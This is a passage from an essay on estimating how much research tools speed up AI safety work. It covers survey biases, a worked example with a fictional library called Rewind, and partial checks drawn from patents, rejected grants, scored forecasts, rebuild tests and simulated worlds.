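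Small differences in wording can change the answer. METR's survey asked how long it would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI, and also what fraction of the value respondents would have produced without it. Someone who would have needed twice as long should have produced half the value in the same time, but the answers to the two questions differed noticeably. Percentages cause further confusion, because working 50% faster saves only a third of the time, while saving 50% of the time means working twice as fast.

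Pride in one's own tool is an obvious source of bias, though the evidence for it is indirect. The programmers in the METR trial had not built Cursor and were still wrong by 39 percentage points, so people can make large errors without such pride. A tool's builder also hears mostly from people who liked it enough to keep using it. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about staff productivity gains, since their answers may be less biased.

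An outside judge can also estimate the speed-up. Epoch AI, a research group, studied changes to the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each change, it had three AI models estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. The models have no memories of doing the work that could bias their estimates. But the engineers chose what code to write with AI available, so the estimates measure the gain in speed rather than in value.

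Forgetting about substitutes is probably the error that matters most for research tools. In the METR trial, "without AI" had a precise definition, in which programmers could use search engines but not generative AI. But a researcher imagining work without TransformerLens may picture writing every script by hand for years, and forget the other open libraries that appeared in 2022 and 2024.

### From two-hour jobs to years of research

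The METR trial tested only one input to a speed-up, the time a tool saves on a job. The programmers did not have to guess when a substitute for the tool would have appeared. Nobody has run a similar experiment with research tools over several years. Such an experiment would require some groups to go without a tool while others used it.

The 19% slowdown itself does not carry over to research tools. Becker and colleagues think AI helped little partly because the programmers knew their projects well and the projects were large and complex. They say their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects. A researcher who adopts a new interpretability library is often doing unfamiliar work, where a tool can help more.

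The programmers' confidence in a wrong answer probably does carry over to researchers. The programmers had just finished the work, knew exactly which tool they had used, and had the same tasks in both conditions. A researcher looking back on three years with a library has none of these advantages. It seems reasonable to infer that the researcher's errors would be at least as large.

The direction of the error is less certain. METR's second trial lost people who were enthusiastic about AI, which probably made the measured gain too small. A survey of a library's users has the opposite problem, because people who found the library useless have stopped using it and are unlikely to answer. No standard discount would correct the guesses, because the programmers in the first trial believed they had saved time when they had lost it, and a discount can't turn a saving into a loss. It is better to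 ask people for a range that can include zero.

Speed-ups on single tasks also lead to smaller speed-ups in finished work, as they did for the GitHub developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected its overall progress to speed up by less than these gains.

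### A procedure for better guesses

The usual question asks one person to combine several difficult judgements in their head. It's better to ask about each one separately, and to ask the people most likely to know:

1. **Name the substitutes.** Pick one downstream result. Ask what its authors would have used if the tool had never existed, including their own scripts and any unfinished or private tools.
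2. **Date each substitute with a range.** Ask for an early, a middle and a late date, rather than a single best guess.
3. **Estimate the share of time saved.** Ask how much longer the result would have taken by the best route available without the tool, one step at a time. Leave out work that people did only because the tool made it cheap, and work that didn't hold up the result.
4. **Ask rivals as well as builders.** Include users who gave up on the tool, and collect everyone's answers before they see each other's.
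5. **Combine the answers.** Work out the lead for each combination of dates, average the leads, and multiply by the average share of time saved. Report the lowest and highest results too.

Suppose a small team releases Rewind, a fictional library that lets researchers restart an AI agent's test run from any point. Another group uses it throughout a 36-month project on catching agents that sabotage their work. When asked how much Rewind helped, its builder says it saved the group a quarter of the work. By that estimate, the project would have taken 48 months without it, so the builder claims a speed-up of a year.

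The group says it would have started with its own scripts. Other possible substitutes were a similar library that a university team had half-written and shelved when Rewind came out, and a private tool that an AI company might have released.

Rewind's builder thinks the university team would have finished its library 12, 20 or 32 months after Rewind appeared. The university team says 4, 8 or 15 months. Both think the company would have released its tool after 12, 24 or 36 months. For simplicity, we treat each side's three dates as equally likely and the two substitutes' dates as independent.

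The lead ends when the first substitute arrives. If the university team would have finished after 20 months, the lead is 12 months for one of the company's three possible release dates and 20 months for the other two. Averaging all nine combinations of university and company dates gives a lead of 17.3 months using the builder's estimates and 8.7 months using the university team's.

The university team thinks Rewind saves 5% of the work compared with decent scripts. Three members of the group that used it recorded their time, and they estimate savings of 20%, 16% and 0%, an average of 12%.

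| Source | Lead | Share of time saved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewind's builder | 17.3 months | 25% | 4.3 months |
| The group that used it | – | 12% | – |
| The university team | 8.7 months | 5% | 0.4 months |
| Average | 13 months | 14% | 1.8 months |

The estimate is therefore a little under two months, with a range from about two weeks to just over four months. Accounting for substitutes cuts the builder's claim from a year to 4.3 months, even if the builder is right about everything else.

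The university team also has a reason to exaggerate, since it may like to think that it had nearly finished. It could show how far it had got by sharing dated code or an old grant application. But the two sides' figures for the lead differ only by a factor of two, while their figures for the time saved differ by a factor of five, so the next few days of work would be better spent timing several researchers on the same step, with and without Rewind.

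## Why guesses can rarely be checked, and what partial checks exist

Timing a few researchers could settle how much work Rewind saves, but not when the university team would have finished its own library. The team shelved the library when Rewind came out, so it was never finished. Nearly every speed-up estimate depends on a hypothetical date like this, and four obstacles make these estimates hard to check.

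### What hides the missing date

The most basic obstacle is that nobody observes the world without the tool. Futures of Science's *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that direct evidence about a counterfactual world is impossible by definition, and that the historian E. H. Carr dismissed questions about such worlds as "parlour games". The usual reply is that any causal explanation already contains a counterfactual. For example, saying that TransformerLens sped up interpretability implies a claim about a world without it.

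The question also has to be precise. In 1919 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington confirmed Einstein's prediction that gravity bends starlight. Eddington was a Quaker who wanted to reconcile British and German scientists after the war. Whether anyone would have made the observation that year if he hadn't been a Quaker depends on whether we imagine him with another religion or with no faith in humanity at all. Similarly, a world in which Nanda stayed at Anthropic differs from one in which he left and wrote something else. Futures of Science recommends changing only the thing in question. This clarifies the question but provides no evidence for an answer.

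The second obstacle is that rivals usually stop once somebody publishes, so a lack of visible rivals is almost no evidence of how replaceable a library was. A good tool also spreads until almost nobody is left to compare its users with. METR had this problem when programmers became unwilling to work without AI. It considered assigning each programmer to work either always or never with AI, but expected even more of the keen users to refuse. The few researchers who don't adopt a popular library usually have a reason, such as working on something it doesn't help with, so comparing them with its users confuses the library's effect with differences in their work.

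The last obstacle is hindsight. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that people who know how events turned out tend to believe, wrongly, that they saw it coming. Someone looking back at a successful library may think it was bound to appear, while its author, who remembers the chance conversation that started the project, may think it nearly didn't. Neither can check their guess, because they have seen events unfold only once.

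Six partial checks get around some of these obstacles:

| Check | Where people have used it | For AI safety tools |
|---|---|---|
| Look for parallel work that began before disclosure | Structural biology, patents | Individual cases |
| Compare early and late disclosure | Patents | A proposal |
| Follow up rejected grant applications | Charity programmes | A proposal |
| Score dated forecasts that a substitute will appear | Science and technology events in general | A proposal |
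| Rebuild the tool from earlier materials | Forecasting past events, which needs the same precautions | A proposal |
| Score forecasts in simulated worlds | Intelligence analysis, tests of AI models | A proposal |

### Rivals who had already started

Rival researchers who stop working on a problem may still leave evidence of their progress. In science, confidential deposits of protein structures and patent disputes have revealed such rivals. In AI safety, researchers can compare the dates of preprints and code. For example, two teams published sparse autoencoder results about three weeks apart.

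Estimating a replacement rate from such dates also requires counting the tools that had no rival. Suppose four of 50 tools had an independent rival within 60 days, too soon for the rival to have started in response. That is 8%, which corresponds to a replacement rate of about 0.5 a year. At a rate of 0.1 a year, we would expect one such rival or none. So a small share of near-simultaneous releases can be evidence of a fairly high rate.

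Counting the similar tools released soon after the first one misses everyone who gave up before publishing and everyone who would have started later. The count can also be too high, because a team that learns it has been beaten may rush out a half-finished version. Now that coding agents can copy a library within days, a release two months later is no longer good evidence that the team started before the first tool came out. The code's commit history is better evidence, when the team makes it public.

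Sealed records could allow more checks. Britain's National Archives keeps many government files closed for 20 years, and Gill and colleagues propose that historians write down what they expect such files to contain, and how confident they are, before the files open. In one case they describe, a historian concluded that Churchill and Roosevelt's friendship had settled the issue of Britain's First World War debts to America by 1940, but archival discoveries later showed that the debts caused tension for decades.

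Funders' rejected applications and companies' private code are also sealed records. Before a funder opened its files, people in the field could predict how many applicants had proposed a given tool. Comparing their predictions with the files would show how well they guess at hidden rivals, but not when those rivals would have finished, because the files record only what people did or planned.

### Patents that became public sooner

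American patent applications used to stay secret until the government granted the patent, which could take years. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, a new law made publication 18 months after filing the default. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, used this change to test whether earlier publication prevents duplication. They counted how often examiners objected to a later application because an earlier patent already covered the idea or made it obvious.

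No single comparison could rule out every other explanation, so they made three:

| Comparison | Fall in objections by American examiners | Fall in objections by European examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed in the month before the law and the month after | 9.9% to 13.3% | 5.4% to 10.2% |
| American and European patents on the same invention | – | 7.2% to 7.3% |
| Patents filed only in America and patents also filed abroad | 3.7% to 4.5% | 2.9% to 4.0% |

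Lück and colleagues summarise the range as 2.9% to 14.3%, but the top figure is on a logarithmic scale and converts to 13.3%. The last comparison probably underestimates the effect, because the law also made inventions filed abroad easier to notice. As a further test, they matched patents whose inventors had used their right to keep the application secret with similar older patents. They found no significant change, as expected if publication was the cause.

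The results are direct evidence that publication diverts some rivals, but most of the overlap continued. Patent records are hard to search, so many inventors may not have noticed the earlier application. A new library is much harder to miss in a field as small as AI safety, so its release could divert a larger share of rivals than a patent does.

A fall in overlapping claims also doesn't prove that anyone changed their research, because a lawyer who reads an earlier application can word the next one to avoid overlap. Lück and colleagues saw no drop in research spending or in the number of patents, and acknowledge that the only saving may have been in legal work. But they also found fewer abandoned applications, which suggests that more than the wording changed.

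Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, studied the same law, which brought publication forward by about two years. Afterwards, similar patents overlapped less, and distant but related patents overlapped more. One explanation is that close competitors avoided ideas that others had already claimed, while inventors in other areas borrowed them. If research tools work the same way, a release stops some people from writing a substitute and gives others something to build on, and the estimate should include both effects.

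AI safety researchers usually post their work as soon as they finish it, so there is rarely a delay between finishing and release to study. Company tools are an exception. Anthropic used its auditing agents for about a year before it released Petri, so someone could compare how many similar tools outsiders started in that year and in the year after. But the comparison would cover only one tool in a fast-moving field, so it would be hard to attribute any difference to the release.

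### Proposals that a funder turned down

A rejected proposal is the closest thing in ordinary research to a world without the tool. GiveWell has occasionally checked what happened to charity programmes it turned down. A funder of research tools could do this systematically by writing down what would count as an adequate substitute for each rejected proposal, then checking every year whether one had appeared and who had built it.

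Suppose a funder rejects proposals for 40 tools. Three years later, the applicants have built 10 of the tools with other money, other teams have built 9, and nobody has built the remaining 21. If the chances stay constant over time, the rate at which each unbuilt tool gets built is 0.21 a year, with 0.11 from the applicants and 0.10 from other teams.

To judge what a tool's authors contributed, the funder should use the 0.10 for other teams. In the earlier example, that gives a speed-up of 9.4 months. To judge what its own grant contributes, it should use the full 0.21, since the applicants might have gone ahead without it. That reduces the speed-up to 7.4 months.

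The main weakness is that rejected proposals differ from accepted ones. A funder may reject a tool because nobody needs it, so nobody else will build it either. Or it may reject the tool because another team is already halfway through building one, so a substitute will appear quickly. These cases bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the biases won't necessarily cancel out.

Comparing only proposals just above and below the cut-off would help, and choosing among them by lottery would help more. But one funder may have only a handful of borderline tools a year. Accepted proposals can also affect rejected ones, because a team that loses to a similar project may give up. The funder would then be measuring what happens after a competitor wins, rather than what happens when nobody builds the tool.

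### Scoring forecasts of a substitute

People can also forecast whether a tool will appear by a certain date and score the forecasts later. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, backed a similar project, SciCast, that collected public forecasts of hundreds of events in science and technology.

Forecasting a substitute for an existing tool doesn't work well, because people have less reason to build a rival once the tool exists. It is better to list tools that researchers lack and define in advance what would count as adequate. The list should stay sealed until the forecasting period ends, since publishing it would tell capable teams what to build.

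Suppose a forecaster gives the chance that each of ten missing tools will appear within a year. The Brier score for each forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the tool appeared and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better.

| Tool | Forecast | Appeared within a year? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| B | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| C | 80% | No | 0.64 |
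| D | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| E | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| F | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| G | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| H | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| I | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| J | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Average | 53% | 4 of 10 | 0.169 |

Giving every tool a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Giving every tool a 40% chance would have scored 0.24, though nobody could have known in advance that 40% was the right share. The forecaster therefore had some ability to predict which tools would appear, but expected 5.3 tools when four appeared.

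If all ten tools were equally replaceable, four in ten getting a substitute within a year would mean a rate of about 0.51 a year, and 53% would mean about 0.76. In the earlier example, these rates give speed-ups of 4.3 and 3.1 months. A forecaster who expects too many substitutes will undervalue tools, and this record would be a reason to adjust the next forecast.

But ten forecasts are too few to rely on. If tool C had appeared, the average score would have been 0.109. The true share of such tools that appear within a year could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, which corresponds to a speed-up of 1.8 to 8.8 months. A funder would need a hundred or more forecasts, perhaps from several forecasters over several years.

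Even a long forecasting record would be based on tools that were missing, and these may differ from the tools people built. Researchers may have left them unbuilt because they were hard to make or unimportant. A forecaster who accurately predicts when missing tools will appear could still misjudge how soon someone would have built a substitute for TransformerLens.

### Rebuilding a tool from earlier materials

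Another check is to give a team, or an AI agent, only what was available before a tool came out, and time how long they take to build a substitute. This would replace a guess with a measurement, at least for the building time.

It is hard to make sure that nobody has seen the answer. AI forecasting researchers have the same problem when they ask models to predict past events. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test in which agents forecast 1,907 questions with known answers while searching a frozen snapshot of the internet. The snapshot limits what an agent can look up, but it can't remove what a model learned in training. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.7's training data, which ran to January 2026, leaked information about an earlier set of questions, so the model couldn't be tested on them fairly.

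A rebuild test needs a model whose training data ends before the tool appeared. For TransformerLens, that means a model from before 2022, and models that old could not do the work. The test is therefore most practical for recent tools. Human programmers who have never heard of the tool could do the rebuild instead, but they are likely to be newcomers, who are slower than the specialists who would have built the substitute.

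A rebuild test also measures only part of the lead. In the earlier example, 12 months passed before somebody decided to build a substitute, and building it took another 10. The test can measure only those last 10 months. As agents get faster, building becomes a smaller part of the lead, so the test covers less of what has to be estimated.

The instructions matter too, because a full description of a library reveals the decisions its author had to make. A harder version would give the team only the complaints researchers had before the tool existed and ask it to propose something. That might even work for a conceptual framework. Someone could give a team the early papers about neurons that respond to several unrelated things and see whether it arrives at superposition, although anyone qualified to try has probably heard of superposition already.

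### Worlds that can be rerun

In a simulated world, researchers can change one thing, run the world again and see what would have happened. IARPA built a research programme on this idea and reports that hundreds of people made predictions in it. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research on how accurate counterfactual forecasts are.

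Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, in which forecasters read a report on one run of a simulation and then predicted what would have happened if some detail had been different. In one run of the computer game Civilization V, the Inca became the dominant empire. The forecasters had to predict whether the Inca would still have dominated if the river around their capital had been dry from the start. The researchers knew the answer because they had run the game many times both ways.

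The forecaster Ezra Karger first worked out how often each outcome occurred in 50 practice games, and only then considered specifics such as the Inca's river. Someone estimating a speed-up can likewise start with a replacement rate from many tools and then adjust it for the tool in question.

Karger's team consisted of superforecasters, people who had scored in the top 2% in earlier tournaments on world events. Thirty of them answered 100 questions across four simulations, and they were 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than a control group of students training as intelligence analysts. A second team, members of the public who followed a set process of working alone and then together, was 0.37 standard deviations more accurate than the control group. A third team did about as well as the students.

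The results suggest that some people and methods are better than others at counterfactual questions. But the teams differed in ability, preparation and method, so it is hard to say which of these mattered. Nobody had published a study of the results when Quartz reported them. In the pandemic simulation, epidemiologists who advised the superforecasters made their own predictions, which were "way off", so expert knowledge of a subject evidently doesn't guarantee good counterfactual forecasts about it.

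In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) studied teams of three in the same programme. Including each person's earlier estimates as well as the final ones improved the teams' forecasts. Giving more weight to people who had been more accurate about what really happened in the simulation made the forecasts very slightly worse. Although the superforecasters' success suggests the opposite, this result is a reason not to assume that someone with a good record on real events, such as the ten missing tools, will be equally good at imagining what would have happened without an existing tool.

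Karger later helped to build a similar test for AI models, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which is set in a strategy game called Freeciv. The researchers copy a saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and let the copy play on. They then score the models' forecasts against what happens in the changed game. Knowing about the change improved all nine models' forecasts slightly on average.

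The models' average error on numerical questions also grew with the forecast horizon, and was almost five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. If the same is true of research, an estimate of when a substitute would have arrived should be much less reliable for a lead of four years than for one of six months.

Lee and colleagues describe their counterfactual results as demonstrations, and warn that skill at the game may not transfer to a world where people adapt. The game's computer-controlled civilisations follow fixed rules, but research teams read each other's papers and respond by giving up, changing direction or hurrying. Those responses largely determine when a substitute appears.
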